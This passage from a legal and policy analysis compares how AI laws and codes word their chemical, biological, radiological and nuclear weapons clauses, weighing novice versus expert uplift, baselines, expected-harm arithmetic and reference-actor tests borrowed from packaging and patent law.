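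The executive order's example refers to "lowering" a barrier, and neither Model A nor Model C lowers it any further. Model B is probably covered because the definition's general words concern how well a model performs and don't require an improvement on earlier models. This result is odd, since the order would then cover a new model that helps only experts but not one that gives novices the same help they already had.

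In the EU, all three developers can argue that their risk falls outside the definition of systemic risk because it isn't specific to the frontier. Signatories to the Code must still assess CBRN risk, but Measure 3.1 lets them study the capabilities of other models on the market, so the older model could lower their estimate of the added risk.

The older model wouldn't necessarily excuse a signatory from outside testing. To rely on it as a "safe reference model", the signatory would need enough information about how it works and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model that quadruples novices' success, as Model A does, provides such grounds. The signatory might also still have to meet the Code's requirements for protecting a model against theft. The EU AI Office exempts a model only if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model anyone can download,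 so matching the older model's help isn't enough.

### The order of questions for any text

An assessor could work through a text in this order, starting with the questions that take the least work to answer and turning to the exclusions only once there is something to exclude.

1. Does the text cover this model and developer? Check computing power, cost and revenue. Under the executive order, the weapons phrase is itself part of the definition of a covered model, so some of this answer has to wait.
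2. Does the text cover this weapon, this kind of help and this much harm? Advice on stealing a finished weapon, for example, fits the order's word "acquire" but not SB 53's "creation or release".
3. What does the phrase do? It may set a requirement, give an example or create an exclusion. SB 53's "expert-level" is a requirement, the order's "non-experts" is part of an example, and SB 1047's "ordinary person" belongs to an exclusion.
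4. Whose ability matters, or how good must the help be? Describe the person precisely enough to recruit one, or name the field whose specialists will grade the help.
5. What could people use without the model? List the sources, including any other AI models that the text counts. If an exclusion has a different baseline from the main test, write down both.
6. Should the test include the model's safeguards? The order disregards them. SB 1047 would have had developers take them into account "as appropriate", and SB 53 concerns help that a model actually provides. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards.
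7. What does the evidence show? Use a trial with people for uplift and specialist graders for quality. Report success rates with and without the model before deciding whether the change is "substantial", "significant" or "material".
8. Does an exclusion remove the harm or risk? Check the source, the form of the information and who could reasonably get it, but only where the text makes each of these relevant.
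9. If the answer so far is no, do any broader words still cover the model? An assessor who stopped after finding that Model B doesn't help novices would miss "such as by" in the order and "includes" in the Code.

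## Choosing the words for a new law

A new weapons clause can name novices, skilled people, both or neither, and drafters can easily overlook this choice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, lists four ways their scope differs: which companies have duties, how large a model must be, which risks count and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. The list doesn't include whose ability counts, though that choice changed several of the answers for the three imaginary models.

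### The case for naming novices

Everyone's safety depends partly on most people being unable to make a biological weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) argues that large language models threaten this protection in particular, because they could make existing capabilities available to more people. Unlike a search engine, a language model can explain complex material to a non-expert and point out things the user didn't know to ask about.

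Far more people lack training in virology than have it, so a tiny gain for each hostile novice could add up. Specialists also have less room to improve. A virologist who would succeed 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points.

Some of the people who have tried to make biological weapons were trained scientists working outside their own field. The lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had a PhD in virology. Sandbrink reports one hypothesis for the cult's failure, that this scientist didn't appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a microbiologist who specialised in food production. Sandbrink thinks a language model might have helped both. A clause about "novices" would probably not cover them, and a clause about "non-experts" would do so only if expertise means training in the weapon's own field.

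The usual objection to worrying about novices is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people rarely write down or can't easily put into words. Sandbrink accepts this for muscle memory, such as how to use a pipette. But a chatbot could supply the small, unpublished adjustments to a procedure, and it could stand in for colleagues from several disciplines.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they rest on the false assumption that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise. They also questioned three language models from 2024 about producing a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. In the final version,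 from December 2025, they conclude that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons. Their conclusion contradicts *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review that found no immediate risk from the models of its time.

The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can sometimes finish difficult chemistry. It gives no success rate, because people who try and fail seldom become case studies. It also involved explosives, which don't require anyone to keep cells alive. The conversations with the models are evidence of Q(M), the quality of the advice when people who understand the subject ask the questions. A novice's uplift could be much smaller. The 2025 laboratory trial is better evidence on uplift, and it found little that its organisers could measure with confidence.

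Still, a statute may last for decades, and manual skill is a poor safeguard to rely on for that long. Sandbrink expects better laboratory robots to reduce the need for manual skill.

### The case for naming skilled people

Skilled attackers are more likely to succeed, and their attacks could be worse. Sandbrink makes this argument mainly about biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents. These tools could increase the harm of the worst possible attacks, perhaps by enabling pathogens substantially worse than anything in nature. They could also make biological weapons more attractive to governments by making the weapons more predictable. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops.

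Skilled people may also get useful help earlier than novices. The case study *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (March 2025) found no example yet of a model succeeding for an unskilled user, or even for an expert who was unaware of the threat. If help reaches well-informed experts first, a law that covers only help to novices will apply late. But this was one case, and models have improved a great deal since.

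Sandbrink also gives the main reply, which is that bioterrorism with a designed pathogen is improbable because very few people want to attempt it and designing one would take significant skill, time and resources even with AI.

A clause about specialists can also hinder honest research. Nearly every virologist who asks a model for help is doing legitimate work, which will suffer if a developer responds to the law by refusing virology questions. By contrast, few untrained people have an innocent need for detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. The problem is smaller under a law like SB 53, which leaves developers free to check who their users are and give virologists fuller answers.

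A drafter worried about experts needs to name skilled people in the law and also cover the tools that might help them most. SB 53 covers only general-purpose models above its computing threshold, and many biological design tools are specialised or small. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a federal bill, shows one way to cover such tools. Its definition of a covered model includes models built to generate material about certain subjects, among them biology, chemistry and nuclear technology.

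Sandbrink's distinction between language models, which help novices, and design tools, which help experts, has become less clear. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents (language models that can operate other software). The agents could manage the first steps of using biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. Sandbrink had predicted that the two kinds of tool would converge in this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already described growing evidence that general-purpose AI lowers some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts. Brent and McKelvey fault existing benchmarks for overlooking how AI can help either group.

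### Counting the expected harm

Which group matters more depends on how many people would try, how much the model would help them and how much damage they would do. Let N be the number of people in a group who attempt an attack in a given period, U their uplift and D the damage from one successful attack. The harm that the model adds is

N × U × D.

These figures are invented, and the unit of damage is one successful attack by a novice. If a model raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point for each of ten hostile novices, it adds 10 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.1 to the expected damage. Hostile specialists are rarer, so suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that there is a single one. If the model raises that specialist's chance of success by 20 points, and the attack would do as much damage as a novice's, it adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02, a fifth of what it adds through the novices.

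If a specialist's attack does ten times the damage, the specialist's figure rises to 0.2 and the ranking reverses. The two groups are equal when a specialist's attack does five times the damage.

A model can also change N and D themselves. Sandbrink warns that more people may try if AI makes the work look achievable, and a model might make a specialist's weapon deadlier. The sum then has to compare the whole situation with the model (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0):

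N₁ × p₁ × D₁ − N₀ × p₀ × D₀,

where p is the chance of success. In the table, the model raises a novice's chance from 1% to 2% and a specialist's from 40% to 60%. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Harm added through novices | Harm added through specialists |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks do equal damage | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| A specialist's attack does ten times the damage | 0.1 | 0.2 |
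| The model encourages five more novices to try | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The model triples the damage from a specialist's attack | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The last figure is 0.1 × (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10), seven times the figure in the row above. A trial that measured only success rates would miss the whole increase.

Casualty thresholds affect the result too. If, in the first row, one in ten successful novice attacks and every successful specialist attack were large enough to count under SB 53, the model would add 0.01 qualifying attacks through novices and 0.02 through specialists. A high threshold therefore gives more weight to skilled attackers, even if the law's weapons clause doesn't mention them.

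The novices' lead in the first row disappears if the drafter's estimate of either the damage or the number of hostile specialists is off by a factor of five. Nobody knows those figures that precisely, which is a good reason for the law to name both groups.

### Naming nobody: the FRONTIER Act

A drafter can also describe the help and leave out the person who receives it, as SB 53 does. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, copies much of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". It also changes "creation" to "development" and adds cyber weapons.

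The new phrase avoids having to define an expert, but it also removes any minimum standard for the quality of the help. Model A, the patient coach with textbook-level knowledge, therefore probably falls under the FRONTIER Act's weapons clause, though probably not under SB 53's. Its facts are available in any library, but its diagnosis of what went wrong in a particular bookkeeper's dish is not published anywhere. Model B falls under both clauses because its advice is better than most specialists'. Model C's status remains arguable because its explanations are unpublished, although they draw on public papers.

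The bill is hard to apply when a free chatbot already gives the same help. The weapons clause doesn't specify which public sources count. The bill's separate exclusion, like SB 53's, counts only sources "other than a foundation model", so a chatbot's answers don't qualify under it. A developer has to reconcile the two passages and could do so in at least three ways.

| What makes help "publicly available" | If a free chatbot already gives the help | Difficulty |
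|---|---|---|
| Any public source, including the developer's own model | The new model's help doesn't count | Once a developer releases a model to everyone, the model's own help becomes public, so the clause would hardly ever apply |
| Any public source except the developer's own model | The new model's help doesn't count | The exclusion's refusal to count chatbots then has almost no effect on weapons advice |
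| Any public source except foundation models | The new model's help can count | The weapons clause doesn't contain those words |

The best reading leaves out all foundation models, because that gives both passages some effect. The weapons clause would cover help that people can get only from foundation models, and the exclusion would still remove a risk that came from public facts included in otherwise original help. But a developer's lawyer could reasonably argue that the drafters meant the two passages to differ, because they wrote "other than a foundation model" in the exclusion but not in the weapons clause a few lines earlier. Courts often treat such differences as deliberate. Repeating the words in the weapons clause would settle the question.

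A clause that doesn't specify a person still needs a baseline person, because "publicly available" depends on who counts as the public. A virologist and a bookkeeper can both download a free technical paper, but only the virologist can use it. If the paper counts as available assistance, the virologist is in effect the clause's baseline person. If it doesn't, the baseline person is closer to SB 1047's "ordinary person". Consultants are similarly hard to classify, because anyone with enough money can hire one, but most would refuse to help with a weapon.

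The bill also keeps SB 53's requirement that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, so an assessor still needs evidence of what a person could do without the model, but the drafters have not specified what kind of person.

Later rules could specify whose capability counts. Under the July text, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. The organisations that assess the largest developers would have to submit their benchmarks and methods before getting a licence. Either step would be a natural place to require tests with both novices and specialists. However, Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow". The rulemaking section lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for a model's computing power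 and a developer's size, but doesn't mention changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Where the federal bills stand

Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It went to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pushed for a committee session in September to amend and vote on it (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

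Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Obernolte was still in talks with Trahan but had not formally joined the revised bill. Bills that haven't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A drafter who wants to borrow the phrase "not publicly available" should therefore check the latest text.

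Two other new bills would make the choice of words matter more. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before developers release advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards (Hashim and colleagues). An unclear weapons phrase in a disclosure law like SB 53 mostly leads to an incomplete document, but in a licensing law it could determine whether a company may release its model. Applicants would therefore have a strong reason to dispute who counts as a novice.

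Older federal proposals identify the danger in other ways. In the 2024 bill with the branch for biology and chemistry models, the definition relies on the subject of a model's outputs. The bill would also have the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to that definition at least every two years, based on what AI models could do by then. A 2025 bill includes "weaponization by foreign adversaries" among its risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That phrase defines the attacker by affiliation, so it covers a virologist in a hostile state's laboratory but not a domestic terrorist, whether novice or expert.

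### Reference actors in other laws

Legislators in other fields have also written rules about people's abilities, and some of their wording is much easier to test than "non-expert" or "expert-level".

The US Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 requires child-resistant packages to be "significantly difficult for children under five years of age to open", a phrase as vague as any in the AI bills. Federal regulations define it with a test. Testers give the package to groups of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, with fixed proportions from each part of that age range. The children have five minutes to open it. Those who fail watch a demonstration and get another five minutes. At least 85% must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still have failed by the end. At least 90% of a separate panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70 must be able to use the package.

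A weapons law could copy this structure. The statute would keep a general phrase such as "substantially lowering the barrier", and a regulation would specify who takes part, what they do and for how long, and which result counts. The two packaging panels show that one rule can have two reference actors with very different abilities.

But a ten-minute test of a child-resistant bottle is much easier to run than an eight-week laboratory study. Testers can also give children the real package, while AI evaluators have to use a harmless stand-in for the weapon. The hardest problem is that few people should succeed at making a weapon, and small success rates make an increase hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 80 people in each group. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300. A regulator would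 have to choose stand-in tasks that novices often complete, and then argue about how well success at those tasks predicts success at the real one.

The EU Code of Practice already defines a precise reference actor, but for model theft rather than misuse. It describes outside attackers as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. Because it specifies the attackers' field, experience, number, time and money, two companies can plan for the same attackers.

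A similar profile for CBRN misuse might describe ten biologists with the same time and budget. That would stop a developer from considering only people without training in biology. It wouldn't settle how much help is too much, or what resources the biologists could use without the model. It would also be harder to test, because a company can't hire biologists to make a weapon the way it can hire professionals to break into its own computers. The law would also need another profile for novices, since a profile of ten specialists wouldn't cover them.

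Patent law has an imaginary reference actor, the "person having ordinary skill in the art". In the United States, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to this person, who knows the relevant published work. Courts decide how skilled the person is from evidence such as the education of people working in the field, the problems they face and how quickly the field changes. A patent must also describe the invention well enough for this person to make and use it without "undue experimentation". To judge this, courts consider how much guidance the patent gives, whether it includes working examples and how predictable the field is.

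The problem in a weapons law is close to the one in patent law, which is whether a piece of text enables somebody to make something. SB 53 would be clearer if it defined "expert-level" as the level of help that a person of ordinary skill in the relevant field could give. The patent rule requires the parties to identify the field and gives them a list of evidence to argue about.

Patent law's imaginary skilled person would work badly as a baseline, however, because that person is presumed to know every published paper, including obscure ones in virology. Patent courts also usually settle questions about this person's skill years after the invention, with paid experts on each side, while an AI developer needs an answer before release. Patent law also faces the problem of a moving baseline. In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for public comments on how AI affects the skilled person's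 level of skill.

### A clause that names both

A drafter could combine these ideas in a clause like this:

> providing assistance that materially increases the chance that any reference actor could create, acquire or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the harm that the weapon could cause, compared with the same actor working without any foundation model

A regulation would then list the reference actors, which should include at least a person with no scientific training since school, a scientist trained in a neighbouring field, and a funded team of specialists. The scientist is included because of cases like Aum Shinrikyo's. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns models whose weights anyone can download, is one place to look for more detailed profiles.

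"Any" means that help to one reference actor is enough, so Model B wouldn't be exempt just because novices gain nothing from it. The words about harm cover a model that makes an expert's weapon deadlier without making success more likely. The comparison leaves out all foundation models, so a new model wouldn't be exempt just because a free chatbot gives the same help. A legislature that thinks this is too strict could have the law compare new models with older ones instead, but then each release would make the next one easier to justify.

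The clause requires evidence about several kinds of people, and trials with people are slow. A regulation could let developers use specialist graders for the funded team and stand-in tasks for the others, and require a full trial only when those results are close to the limit. Developers might also test only for the listed actors, so the list should be a minimum, like the lists that follow "including" in the EU Code.

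The comparison "without any foundation model" will also become harder to test as more people learn science with chatbots, because participants will keep what they have already learned even if a trial blocks the chatbots for eight weeks. The regulation should therefore require developers to report how much each participant has used AI before. The agency should also review the list every year, as the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have to do for safety frameworks.
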